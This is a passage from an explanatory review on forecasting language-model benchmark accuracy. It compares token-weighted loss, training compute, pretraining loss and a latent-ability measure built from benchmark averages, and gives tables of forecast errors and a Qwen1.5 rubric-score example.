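To find the weights, they add a small trainable layer to a 1.8B language model, which then outputs a weight for each token in the text. They fit the S-curve to a group of smaller models, adjust the layer to reduce the error, and repeat. The text consists of 550 examples, mostly taken from the benchmarks themselves. In one example, several people repeatedly swap coloured balls, and the high-weight tokens are those a model can predict only by tracking who holds which ball.

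They then predicted the accuracy of models they had not used in the fit, mostly larger ones such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, converted from their squared errors.

| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Plain average loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4.8 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 7.9 | 27.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 6.7 | 5.6 |
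| C-Eval (Chinese exam) | 6.1 | 16.3 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam) | 5.8 | 16.4 |

Weighting reduced the error by more than half on five benchmarks and slightly increased it on HellaSwag. The gain is large enough to suggest that the plain average discards useful information. However, the layer has many more trainable parameters than there are models to fit, so the method needs to be tested on new models to check for overfitting.

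The method also measures the larger model's loss before predicting its accuracy, so the larger model has to exist already. To predict the accuracy of a planned model, a developer would first have to forecast its loss on each important token. Ge and colleagues tested only benchmarks with fixed answers and left subjective evaluation to future work. For BiGGen Bench, a researcher could try measuring loss on the reference answers and fitting separate weights for each capability, such as planning or tool usage.

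### When parameter count is the wrong axis

Developers often keep the size of their best models secret, so a fit against parameter count must either leave out the models people most want to compare or rely on guesses about their sizes. Ruan and colleagues had no sizes for GPT-4 or Claude 2, but they predicted both models' scores on AgentBench, a test of multi-step computer tasks, using the models' results on ordinary benchmarks and a curve fitted to weaker models. The typical error was about 1.5 percentage points.

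Distillation makes parameter count misleading even when developers publish it. A small model that learns from a larger model's answers benefits from training that its size does not reflect. Training compute is also misleading if it leaves out the compute used to produce those answers. Microsoft's Phi models, which learned partly from synthetic text, were much more capable than other models with similar training compute. Ruan and colleagues think the likely reason is that the compute used to produce the synthetic text was not counted.

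Long reasoning at test time also weakens the link between parameter count and score. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can score much higher than when it answers directly, so one parameter count corresponds to several scores. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 7B model that writes 10,000 tokens does about as much computation as a 70B model that writes 1,000.

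Ruan and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics word problems rose about twice as steeply with ability when models wrote out their reasoning. A scaling study of recent models should fix the number of tokens each model may write, or plot a separate curve for each token limit.

### Compute, loss and latent ability

Three other quantities could replace parameter count on the horizontal axis.

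**Training compute** accounts for the amount of training data as well as the model's size, and developers know it before training starts. It does not reflect the quality of the data. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models that differed only in the mixture of web pages, code, mathematics and other text they were trained on. Models trained with the same compute got different scores on HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard.

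**Pretraining loss** measures what a model has learned, whatever its size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the same data with equal loss have about equal capabilities, even if their size, architecture or training settings differ. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) restates this finding and adds a check on two transformer designs, whose scores on several easy tests followed a single trend. The relation breaks down when the training data change, which limits its use for comparing models from different developers. It also doesn't establish what score a given loss predicts on a test that small models cannot yet do.

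Loss itself is harder to forecast than its smooth curves suggest. One study found regular scaling laws in models as small as 4M parameters, but only after the researchers tried hundreds of training settings at each size. With four settings per size, they could see no law. When they fitted the same formula to separate samples of 128 training runs, the curves agreed near the tested sizes but diverged at larger ones, because the samples gave very different estimates of the loss that remains at unlimited scale.

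**Latent ability** is an underlying level of skill that researchers infer from results on many tests. Ruan and colleagues collected scores on standard benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that vary most between models. The main combination, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the main combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they gained from the same compute.

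This ability measure predicted the scores of stronger models much better than compute did. For four tasks with reported jumps, the table converts the squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Task | Forecast from compute | Forecast from ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Persian questions | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

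The Qwen1.5 models make it possible to try a simple version of this on rubric scores. Instead of principal components, one can take the plain average of the seven benchmark scores that Ruan and colleagues list for each model. Fitting the five models up to 14B against each axis gives these forecasts:

| Horizontal axis | Reasoning, 32B | Reasoning, 72B | Tool usage, 32B | Tool usage, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
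| Parameter count | 3.32 | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.58 |
| Training compute | 3.28 | 3.47 | 3.15 | 3.38 |
| Benchmark average | 3.21 | 3.34 | 3.06 | 3.22 |
| Actual score | 3.31 | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.99 |

The benchmark average best predicts the 72B model's score on both capabilities. Its errors are 0.09 and 0.23 marks, compared with 0.42 and 0.59 for parameter count. These results come from only one model family, and parameter count best predicts the 32B model's reasoning score.

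The comparison is not quite fair, because the 72B model has no benchmark average until someone trains and tests it. If a forecaster first predicts that average from training compute, and then predicts the rubric score from the average, the 72B forecasts return to 3.47 for reasoning and 3.36 for tool usage, almost the same as the forecasts made directly from compute. Latent ability is therefore most useful for forecasting how an existing model will score on an expensive test that no one has yet run on it. For an untrained model, it adds little in this example, and the accuracy of the forecast is limited by how well compute predicts ability.
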